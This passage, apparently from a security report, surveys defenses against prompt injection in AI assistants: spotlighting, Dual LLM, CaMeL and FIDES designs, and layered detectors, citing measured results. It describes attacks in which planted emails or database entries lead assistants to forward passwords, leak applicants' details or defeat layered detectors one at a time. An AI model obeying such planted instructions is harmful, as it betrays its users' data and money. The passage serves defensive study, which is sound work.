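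A browser compares two strings and must refuse to run the script if the nonce is missing or wrong, regardless of what the script says. A model, however, reads the marker, the warning and the injection together, and all three influence what it writes next. A persuasive enough injection can therefore succeed without the attacker guessing the marker, so the one in 3.2 million odds of guessing it are a poor guide to the attack success rate.

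Leaving out the token also has opposite effects in the two defenses. A nonce marks scripts the site trusts, so if a developer forgets to add it, the script doesn't run and someone notices. Because spotlighting marks text the developer distrusts, an attachment that the software fails to mark looks like trusted text, and the assistant continues with no sign of an error. OpenClaw's labeling of group chat messages had a fault of this type.

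A developer can reduce this risk by marking all text as untrusted unless it comes from a short list of trusted sources. The model will usually treat the marked text as untrusted, but not always.

### How far rising resistance goes

The best reply to David C is that a tendency can become strong enough to rely on. People rely on many systems that sometimes fail, and the measured failure rates of language models are falling quickly. In OpenAI's internal test, the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between two generations of models.

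At those rates, an email assistant that receives 10 attacks a day, or 3,650 a year, would have about 138 successful attacks a year with the older model and eight with the newer one. The real numbers could be lower, since ordinary spam is probably less effective than OpenAI's automated attacker. This large benefit requires no extra work from the assistant's owner, and it may be enough for an assistant that only writes summaries and cannot send data out.

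The reply is weaker when an attacker has chosen a particular victim. Astra failed on 0.21% of queries in one test and in 8.5% of scenarios in another, which allowed 15 attempts at each. The tests used different attacks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Still, 8.5% is high if the scenarios include unauthorized payments, and a determined attacker may send more than 15 emails and learn from each failure.

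Falling attack success rates on a given test also become less informative over time. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Those scores are a sign of progress against the tested attacks, but new attacks can still use strategies that the tests never included, as happened with the agents trained on PISmith's collection.

Better evidence would come from outside attackers who know the defense, have many attempts at each goal, and report how many goals they achieved at least once. If resistance kept rising in these tests, the lack of a guaranteed boundary would matter less for everyday tasks. The owner of an assistant that can transfer money would also need to know which goals attackers still achieved, because the payment tool could be exposed even if the average success rate were low.

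## Interfaces that keep data from becoming commands

An assistant that can transfer money needs a design that prevents a stranger's email from determining the recipient, however the model responds to it. Web developers have something close to this for SQL injection and XSS. They changed the interfaces between programs rather than making databases and browsers better at recognizing attacks. The new interfaces stop programmers from passing plain text where the receiving program would run it as code.

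### How an interface can refuse plain text

A parameterized query works because the database fixes the structure of the command before it uses the visitor's text. Programmers can still miss this protection because the function that runs a parameterized query usually also accepts a command pasted together from pieces of text. They may be tempted to paste because a placeholder can stand for a value, such as a customer's name, but not for the name of a table or column.

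*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article from Google's security team, describes a database interface the company uses in its own code. The interface rejects ordinary text and accepts only a special type of value, which programmers can build only from text written in the program itself or from trusted configuration files. They therefore have to pass a visitor's text separately, as a parameter. According to the article, SQL injection is "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

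Automatic escaping does a similar job for web pages. When developers escape text by hand, someone who retrieves an album name from storage can't easily tell whether a colleague has already escaped it. Google's template systems escape text automatically and give the result its own type, so a program can distinguish safe text from ordinary text.

Trusted Types brings this approach into the browser. It targets DOM XSS, in which a page's own scripts turn an attacker's text into code. Suppose a script on the photo-sharing site's search page copies the search term from the web address into the page. An attacker can send someone a link with code in place of the search term, and the script will insert that code.

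About 60 browser functions can turn text into code like this. W3C's draft standard *Trusted Types* (2024) lets a site restrict them to typed values that an attacker can't forge. The site's developers write short functions, called policies, that create these values, for example after removing any scripts from the text. The browser then refuses any ordinary text passed to one of the 60 functions, so a security reviewer can concentrate on a few policies instead of reading the whole program.

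Google also catches the mistake earlier. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes changes to the compilers that process the company's browser code. The compilers reject every direct use of a dangerous function, without checking whether that use is safe. Developers see the error while still writing the code, and they can't add code with errors to the company's shared repository. A security expert reviews any request for an exception.

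### Google's results

In December 2023, The Register quoted figures from Daniel Vogelheim, a software engineer at Google. XSS had fallen from 30% of the rewards in Google's bug bounty program in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. All of the 2023 XSS rewards were for sites that Google had not yet moved to Trusted Types. In three years, Google had not learned of any XSS flaw on a site that used Trusted Types, whether from outside researchers, real attacks or its own research.

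A slide in Weichselbaum's *Modern Security Features for web applications* (2023) gives 35.6% for 2018 instead of 30%. Neither source explains the difference. The slide is labeled "payouts", so it probably measures money, while Vogelheim may have meant the number of rewards. Both figures could then be correct if the average XSS report earned about 29% more than the average non-XSS report. The difference matters little here, since XSS's share fell about sevenfold from 30% and almost ninefold from 35.6%.

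In *Trusted Types*, an earlier progress report on Google's rollout, Kotowicz (2021) wrote that Google had moved 130 services to Trusted Types and had seen no DOM XSS in them. Kotowicz also examined DOM XSS flaws that outsiders had reported and Google's static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) had missed. Trusted Types could have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from faults in the software that removes scripts from text, from the old AngularJS framework, and from old code that Google had exempted from the rules.

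According to a footnote in the same report, more than half of the DOM XSS came from faulty script removal, which Trusted Types would not have fixed. This contradicts the 61% unless the footnote covers only the flaws that would have remained with Trusted Types in place, as Kotowicz probably meant.

### How much credit Trusted Types deserves

XSS's share of rewards could have fallen because Google paid more for other kinds of bug, but if XSS rewards had stayed the same, all other rewards would have had to grow about tenfold in five years to bring that share from 30% down to 4.1%. Google's bug counts also suggest a real decline. *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024) cites more than 100 XSS flaws a year in data from 2020, and almost none by 2024 in the hundreds of applications built on the company's hardened frameworks.

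The decline is harder to attribute to any one measure. By July 2024, Google was enforcing Trusted Types on about 600 applications and strict CSP on more than 900, and had also introduced automatic escaping and the compiler checks. Trusted Types addresses only DOM XSS, which made up more than half of the XSS flaws reported to Google, so it can't by itself explain why the migrated sites had no XSS of any kind.

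The 61% estimate also suggests that other things besides Trusted Types helped. Some of the flaws that Trusted Types can't prevent would probably have appeared on the migrated sites within three years if those sites had otherwise been like the rest of Google's. But these sites were not typical. The first 130 services all used Google's main web framework, and the rollout built on earlier work to give them a strict CSP. The sites that still had XSS in 2023 may have had older and messier code, which would have made them harder to migrate and more likely to contain flaws.

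Google reported all of these results itself. This is less of a problem than it would be for a vendor's count of blocked attacks, because Google's bug bounty program pays outsiders to find the XSS flaws that Google says are missing from the migrated sites.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that Google nearly eliminated XSS by applying the whole set of safe interfaces everywhere and enforcing their use with software. That is a stronger result than any filter or CSP has achieved, but it doesn't show how well Trusted Types would work alone on an ordinary company's website.

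### Results outside Google

Other companies have adopted Trusted Types but have published little about its effect. Kotowicz reports that a checking tool found 108 violations in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, an editor with nearly a million lines of code, and that developers could fix 75% of them trivially. The editor has enforced Trusted Types since January 2021. Facebook found many more scattered problems when it first tested enforcement on its main site. A Meta engineer later called the feature useful, according to The Register, but gave no count of flaws before and after.

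Google also has unusual control over its developers' tools. It keeps its code in one repository, runs its own compilers, and can change hundreds of applications at once. In 2023, its security team added Trusted Types to 176 services and removed 438 unsafe uses of browser functions from old code. A company that depends on libraries from dozens of other developers would have to wait for them to update their code or replace it. Many programmers also find it difficult to write a safe policy.

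XSS and SQL injection ranked second and third in the 2023 CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, although parameterized queries, a very effective remedy for SQL injection, had been available for decades. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* argues that developers can't apply complicated advice correctly thousands of times, even when they understand it. On this view, the rankings show that an optional safe interface is not enough, but they are not evidence against one that developers have to use.

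Browser support has also taken time. Chrome introduced Trusted Types in 2020, and Safari added it in version 26. Frédéric Wang's *Intent to ship* (2025) announced a plan to turn it on by default in Firefox 148, but Can I use's compatibility table, *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation*, lists it as off by default in that version. Visitors with unsupported browsers still get much of the benefit, because developers remove most DOM XSS flaws while rewriting the site's code to comply.

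### An assistant whose planner never reads the email

Nobody has built a language model with a separate input for data that works as reliably as a database parameter. A developer can still separate data from commands outside the model, by using two models with ordinary software between them. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The planner model chooses the actions and never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a reader model that has no tools.

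Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages about an office move and send the summary to the user's manager.

1. The planner receives the request and a list of the available tools. Before anything opens the mailbox, it writes a plan: fetch the messages, have the reader summarize the relevant ones, and send the result to the manager.
2. Ordinary software fetches the messages and stores them under a name, such as "emails". The planner can refer to that name but can't see the text behind it.
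3. The software gives the messages to the reader. One is from a stranger and contains an order to forward the company's passwords. The reader may obey, but it can only write text.
4. The software stores whatever the reader wrote as "summary" and sends it to the manager, as the plan requires.

The stranger's email can't add a step to the plan or change the manager's address, even if the injection in it completely fools the reader.

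CaMeL, a 2025 system that uses this design, has the planner write its plan as a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't create a new one. If the plan is to decline a meeting when the calendar is full and accept it otherwise, a false calendar entry could make the assistant decline the meeting but could not make it delete the calendar.

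Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, place this design among six patterns for building assistants. All but the last mainly protect against text from third parties, and they differ in how much freedom they leave the assistant:

| Pattern | What limits the assistant | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
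| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner passes on the reader's text without seeing it | Corrupt the reader's text |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Corrupt the reader's text |
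| Context minimization | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

The action selector is the safest and least useful of these. It suits a shop's chatbot that only has to link customers to their last order or the password settings, but it couldn't summarize an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend deliberately restricting what it can do.

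### Tracking where text came from

A fixed plan isn't enough if the details of an action come from an email. For example, a user may ask the assistant to send the quarterly figures to whoever requested them. The plan is safe, but the email requesting the figures may have come from a stranger. The software has to track where the address came from and treat one from an untrusted message differently from one the user typed.

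FIDES, a system from Microsoft, does this with labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people allowed to read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

- The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.
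- readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), meaning that only people allowed to read both may read the result.

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One basic rule permits an important action only if untrusted text had no influence on the decision to take it. Another permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

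On their own, these rules would stop an email assistant almost immediately, because everything the planner decides after reading a stranger's message counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore gives the planner names in place of untrusted text, as in the four steps above. The planner can still read the text itself, but its later decisions are then restricted.

The planner can also ask the reader for a very short answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry created if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The reader tells the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the reader fills in a form with the date, time and participants, and the software creates the entry. An attacker can invent a meeting, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. The owner has to relax the policy slightly to let the planner see the answer, because even a yes or no comes from untrusted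 text.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks without any defense and none with FIDES and its policies. AgentDojo's own software recorded three with FIDES, which the researchers dismissed after inspection. They generally did not count cases where a policy had blocked or permitted the attacker's action, or where the attack had only altered some text.

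Two features of the test made the assistant easier to protect. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack would come from. A company would have to decide for itself which of its data an outsider might write. The attacks were also fixed in advance, although this matters less than it does for a detector, because better wording doesn't help an attacker if the software never lets the text influence the choice of action.

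The assistant completed far fewer tasks with this protection, even when nobody was attacking:

| | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no defense | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Tasks completed with labels and policies only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks completed with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

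The last row explains much of the pattern. In nearly all the email and calendar tasks, the request names the action, so a planner can work without reading the mail. Many banking tasks tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what FIDES is supposed to prevent. The travel result seems to have a different cause. GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden names, and replacing it with o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks.

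Better models also lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent hands work to several others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add a description of the format of each tool's output, because the planner must specify in advance how to handle output it can't read. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL.

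A loss of 13 points is still large for a product people use every day. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing such systems with an undefended assistant is misleading, because many real assistants ask for the user's approval before doing anything important. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files by itself but asks before most other actions. The paper therefore measures how much an assistant can do without interrupting its user.

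They also built a successor to FIDES, called Prudentia, whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. With the model o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were as follows:

| Assistant | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policies only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
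| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, the protection makes the assistant more useful, because software can approve many of the actions that a person would otherwise have to check. The measure somewhat overstates this advantage, because the researchers counted approvals only in tasks the assistant completed. In most of the failed tasks, it kept trying actions that broke the policy, so a real user would have seen more approval requests than the table shows.

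Prudentia reduces interruptions partly by letting the user approve a whole message at once. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of each job. But a mistake then does more harm, because one careless click also makes any instruction hidden in the email trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would always notice and refuse an attack, although they also warn that people who see too many requests stop reading them.

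### What the guarantees leave out

None of these designs ensures that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reader to produce an empty summary. A stranger could also make the summary falsely state that the office move has been canceled. The planner would then send the manager false information even though it followed its plan perfectly.

A parameterized query doesn't guarantee that the data is true either, since a customer can type a false name. But the false name affects only that customer's record, whereas one hostile email can change how the reader describes all the others. The map-reduce pattern limits this problem by giving each email to a separate reader. The hostile email can then distort only its own description, but the assistant can no longer notice when two messages contradict each other.

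Private information can still leak through a message the user requested. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question using recent emails. A hidden instruction in the supplier's message could make the reader include something confidential, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it could use invisible characters to avoid the user's notice. A rule about who may read each email would block the reply, but the policies Kolluri and colleagues describe allow a message if either the decision to send it was trusted or all its recipients may read the contents. The user's request satisfies the first condition, so the leak could go through. Requiring both conditions would prevent the leak, but would also block many ordinary replies to people outside the company.

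FIDES also permits small leaks through the assistant's behavior. If the assistant sends a message only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the message can infer that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would block too much normal work.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The user asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. It ended up in the summary, which the coordinator pasted into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the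 attacker.

Parameterized queries were designed to prevent this same mistake, and the remedy is much the same. In the researchers' revised system, each request between agents keeps instructions and data in separate parts. Software rejects any request in which the instructions depend on a tool's output. In a test with 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and zero with the revised system. The fall from 0.2% to zero is small, but every attack that succeeded against the separate copies had used this gap, and an attacker who knew about it could presumably have used it more often. The test used CaMeL without policies on where data may go, so it provides little evidence about leaks.

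### Which tasks can have the web's level of protection

An assistant can get close to the protection of a parameterized query when the user's request fixes both the action and the recipient, as in "Send today's schedule to my manager" or "move all invoices into this folder." An attacker may alter what the manager reads or get the wrong file moved, but can't turn the request into a payment. If the owner can tolerate those errors, the remaining risk is probably acceptable even against a determined attacker.

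Requests are harder to secure when they leave details to the email. When a user asks the assistant to pay an attached bill, the account number has to come from the bill. Labels can mark the number as untrusted but can't establish whether it is correct. The assistant can check the number against a list of known suppliers or ask the user, and the safety of the payment then depends on that check.

Separating commands from data largely fails as a protection when the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, because the user has then made the email a source of commands. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content. They also observed that people often delegate in this way. Five defenses in their comparison almost completely stopped fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini,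 but of these only Progent also withstood their adaptive attacks. Progent restricts the tool calls an agent may make, which depends on knowing what the user wanted done.

Google's experience suggests that a company that makes the assistant, the mailbox and the calendar is best placed to build these systems, because it can label every message as it arrives and refuse any tool that ignores the labels. An assistant that connects to hundreds of tools from other developers is more like the ordinary web, where one careless connection can undo the separation between data and commands. The agent results also come from benchmarks, whereas Google could count flaws in products that outsiders were being paid to attack. Until someone publishes similar figures for a deployed assistant, the case for these designs rests mainly on how they work, and their owners should still test whether the software enforces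 the rules.

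## Whether several layers stop more than one

None of the defenses described so far protects an assistant in every task, so most owners combine several imperfect layers. The usual argument is that the layers' miss rates multiply. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, the second misses a tenth of what gets past the first, and the third misses a tenth of what is left. The three layers together then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks.

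This works only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that got past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks defeat every layer, perhaps because they read like ordinary business email, and that misses among the other 95% are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall if it misses about 5.3% of those other attacks:

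0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10

The three layers together then miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5% of attacks, fifty times the naive figure. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the naive figure to 0.01% and leave the real one at about 5%. Testing each layer separately can't reveal the problem, because each one misses 10% in both cases. An attacker who finds one of the attacks in that 5% can also keep sending it.

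### Programs and products that fail together

Engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and the computer accepts the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million simulated cases.

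Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared failures occurred in programs from different universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program, and that extra versions might still help, though less than the theory predicts.

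Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Among the programs written in Rust, six shared failures would have been expected if failures were independent, but there were 424. Many detectors and output checks are also language models, so buying them from different vendors may not make their mistakes independent.

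Security products came much closer to independence in a 2014 test. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo studied attacks that install harmful software when someone simply opens a web page. They followed links from spam on deliberately vulnerable computers and recorded the email, web addresses, network traffic and files behind each of 1,463 infections. They then gave each of more than 40 products the part of this data it was built to inspect. They sorted the attacks into 36 groups with similar emails and gave a product credit for a group only if it caught every attack in it.

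The best antivirus program caught 29 groups, and the best service for flagging dangerous web addresses caught 22. If the two failed independently, an average of 2.7 groups would get past both. Three did, and a spam filter caught all three. Across all pairs of products, misses overlapped only slightly more than they would if the products failed independently.

Even a slight overlap can be costly, though. Boggs and colleagues give the example of two products that catch 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2 between their results, and expect them to catch slightly less than 98% together. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates and *r* is the correlation, then

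share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

In their example this is 0.02 + 0.024, so the two products together catch 95.6% of attacks and miss 4.4%, more than twice the 2% they would miss if they failed independently.

The spammers in this test sent the same attacks to everyone, without targeting any particular combination of products. The near-independence may not hold against an attacker who tailors attacks to a specific combination.

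### LLMail-Inject

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant. To succeed, an email had to get past the defenses and make the assistant send a particular message to the attacker's address. Participants knew which defenses they faced and roughly how each worked. After every attempt, they learned whether a detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had sent the message. They couldn't see the assistant's answers, the developer's instructions or the exact markers used for spotlighting.

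The defenses were spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, TaskTracker (which reads a model's internal state) and a language model acting as a judge. One setting combined all of them. The table's middle column shows how many teams succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when they had to steal a figure from another email. The last column comes from a later test, in which the researchers ran the detectors on 25,323 emails that had made an assistant send a message:

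| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Emails flagged in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 76.1% |
| Judge | 31.8% | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | 99.8% |

Attackers succeeded about half as often against the full stack as against the best single defense. This is a substantial gain against well-informed attackers, although multiplying their success rates against the four separate defenses would have predicted a lower rate, 4.4%. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since a team skilled enough to beat one defense is more likely to beat another. The percentages also seem to come from small counts (31.8% is 7 of 22 teams, for example), so the differences are imprecise.

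In a second phase with improved defenses, nobody beat the full stack protecting GPT-4o-mini. But a snapshot of the leaderboard shows that only three teams had beaten the judge alone on one of the same levels, so the other layers had little left to stop. Abdelnabi and colleagues also changed several defenses at once and say they can't separate the effects.

The later test gives a better measure of overlap. The judge missed 0.6% of the 25,323 emails, and a combination of the judge, the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker missed 0.2%, or about 50. If their misses had been independent, the four together would have missed about two. An email that one detector misses is evidently harder for the others to catch too. The newer version of TaskTracker missed 11.9% of the emails. The older version caught only 39% of those, compared with 76% of all the emails, and the classifier caught 36%, compared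 with 60%.

False alarms also add up across detectors. On 1,000 real business emails, the detectors individually flagged between 0% and 5.7%, and together they flagged 10%. At that rate, an assistant that reads 10,000 legitimate emails a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. These figures use the contest's cutoffs, while the later test used stricter ones for some detectors, so the false alarm rate that accompanies 99.8% detection may not be exactly 10%.

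### Two stacks tested with fixed attacks

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested four layers of defense around a programming tutor that should give students hints but not solutions. The test used 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions, all generated in advance. The attacks were direct injections, since the attacker is the student. Pattern rules alone let through 69.65% of the attacks, and the full stack let through 46.34%, with no false alarms. The extra layers caught about a third of the attacks that the rules missed.

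One of those extra layers could not have blocked anything in this test, because it looks for students who keep triggering the other layers and the test consisted of isolated questions. The rest of the stack shared a weakness in Portuguese, letting through 73.5% of Portuguese attacks compared with 25.1% of English ones, partly because its patterns covered Portuguese poorly. NeMo Guardrails, a single guardrail that calls a language model, did much better than the stack. On its most lenient setting, it let through 2.4% of attacks and raised no false alarms, but it took more than a second per question.

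Maiorano also sent the 171 attacks that got past the stack to a working tutor, and none produced a solution. The model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. This makes the stack's contribution hard to judge, because the tutor might also have refused the attacks that the stack blocked, in which case the stack prevented no harm in this test.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tried every combination of three layers on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The first layer screens the user's message. The second labels each piece of text by source and scans the retrieved documents, and the third checks the answer. The attacks were fixed, and the researchers assumed an attacker who didn't know about the defense. The results are averages over three models:

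| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input screen | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screen and source labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input screen and output check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Every layer helped in every combination, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Used alone, the layers cut the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6. Used together, they cut it by 60.1 points. These figures come from Ahmed and colleagues, who nevertheless claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum.

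Assuming the layers work independently gives a fairer standard than adding their effects. Under that assumption, about 17% of attacks would succeed against the full stack, so the reported 11.3% is lower than independent layers would achieve. This can happen when layers specialize. For example, the input screen does not check retrieved documents, but the second layer does.

In the last row, however, the full stack has a lower false positive rate than the input screen alone, even though it includes that screen. An extra layer can't unblock a question that the screen has already blocked. Ahmed and colleagues explain that fewer injections reach the output check, but this doesn't account for the lower rate, which counts only harmless questions. Unless they changed the settings, something is wrong with that row, and the results for pairs of layers are safer to rely on. All three pairs came within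 six points of the result expected if the layers worked independently.

### A check on the model's own reply

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests layers against users who make harmful requests. This differs from prompt injection through a planted email, but the experiment separates the effects of input and output layers unusually well.

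One input layer was a form of spotlighting, and the other reminded the model of its safety obligations. For the output check, the same model reread its reply in a fresh context and judged whether it was harmful. The researchers used 300 harmful requests, first with fixed wording and then with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts at each. The attacker saw every reply and learned whether the attempt had worked. The results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

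| Defense | Success with fixed wording | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both input layers | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Both input layers and the output check | 9.7% | 45.0% |

Adding the reminder to spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by two percentage points, and the output check then stopped nearly half of the remaining attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same steps lowered the rate from 7.0% to 6.0% and then to 4.0%. Within ten attempts, 11.7% of attacks on Llama succeeded against the full stack and 16.3% against the reminder alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The output check depends on the model's ability to recognize harm in its own replies, which evidently varies between models.

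Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two input layers fail together because both rely on the model continuing to follow an added instruction. Their evidence is modest, since the reminder failed on 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting, compared with 60% of all requests. The argument for the output check is more convincing, because the model doesn't see the attacker's message when it rereads the reply.

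An earlier version of the defense used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, so that the protection would not affect harmless users. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. If owners skip expensive checks on messages that look harmless, those checks protect only against attacks that the first layer flags.

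### What made a second layer useful

Layers added most when they received different information. The antivirus program read a file while the other product looked up a web address, and the output check examined a reply that didn't exist when the input layers ran. Boggs, Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in *Synthetic Data Generation and Defense in Depth Measurement of Web Applications*. They attacked a simulated blog in two ways and monitored it with 19 sensors on its network, database, files and operating system. One attack left no trace in the database, so the database sensors could catch at most half of the attempts. Some other sensors caught only the half that the database sensors missed, so a pair with one sensor of each kind could catch every attempt. Testing the sensors one at a time would have made both look poor, although a perfect score against two attacks doesn't predict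 performance on a real site.

A later layer helps mainly because it has more information to check. An assistant's proposed payment shows where the money would go, which may not be obvious from the email that prompted it. A later layer is less useful if it repeats an earlier test. In Ahmed and colleagues' design, the scan of retrieved documents uses a shortened version of the input screen's pattern list, so wording that avoids one will probably avoid the other.

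Layers that use different mechanisms but the same information have a less consistent record. The students in 1986 wrote different programs from one specification and still made the same mistakes. In LLMail-Inject, the judge caught most of what the classifier missed, but because the judge was far better overall. Adding the classifier to the judge reduced the misses only from 0.6% to 0.4%.

### Defeating the layers one at a time

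A critic could object that all these calculations overstate the protection, because an attacker who learns which layer blocked an attempt can work on that layer alone. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, an attacker would need about 1,000 random attempts to get past three independent layers that each let through a tenth of attempts, but only about 30 if they could beat each layer separately. EchoLeak, in which one email got past every layer around Microsoft's Copilot, shows that people can do this with real products.

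In LLMail-Inject, changing an attack to get past one layer often seems to have stopped it from working on another, which the comparison with a lock assumes doesn't happen. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged, but only 4% of those that no detector flagged. Disguising an instruction from the detector probably made the assistant less likely to follow it. The real difference may be smaller, because some of the unflagged emails were not serious attacks. Participants could practice on each defense separately, as the objection supposes, but the full stack still stopped more teams than any single layer.

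Hiding which layer responded may not help much. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their test on 100 requests with an attacker that never saw the replies. It succeeded on 41 against the full stack on Qwen. An attacker that saw the replies succeeded on 48, and fixed wording succeeded on 11. Most of the attacker's advantage over fixed wording came from trying again, and the gap between 41 and 48 could be chance.

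Layers can slow an attacker down. Before their first success in LLMail-Inject, teams failed an average of 89 times against the classifier and 506 times against the judge. An automated attacker can make five hundred attempts with little effort, so the delay is useful mainly if someone notices the attempts. The contest did not penalize failed attempts, but a company could block a sender after a few flagged emails. A patient attacker might then change addresses or practice on a private copy of the system.

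Maiorano's tutor and the chatbot from Ahmed and colleagues both alert on repeated blocked attempts, but neither test measured how well the alerts work. The best evidence that layers help with detection still comes from Vercel, whose second layer showed what had got past its firewall during the React2Shell emergency.

### Measuring what a layer adds

The most direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to remove it and test the rest of the stack again. Ahmed and colleagues' results allow this comparison:

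| Layer | Fall in attack success when used alone | Rise when removed from the full stack |
|---|---|---|
| Input screen | 27.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Source labels | 19.6 points | 15.4 points |
| Output check | 32.8 points | 20.2 points |

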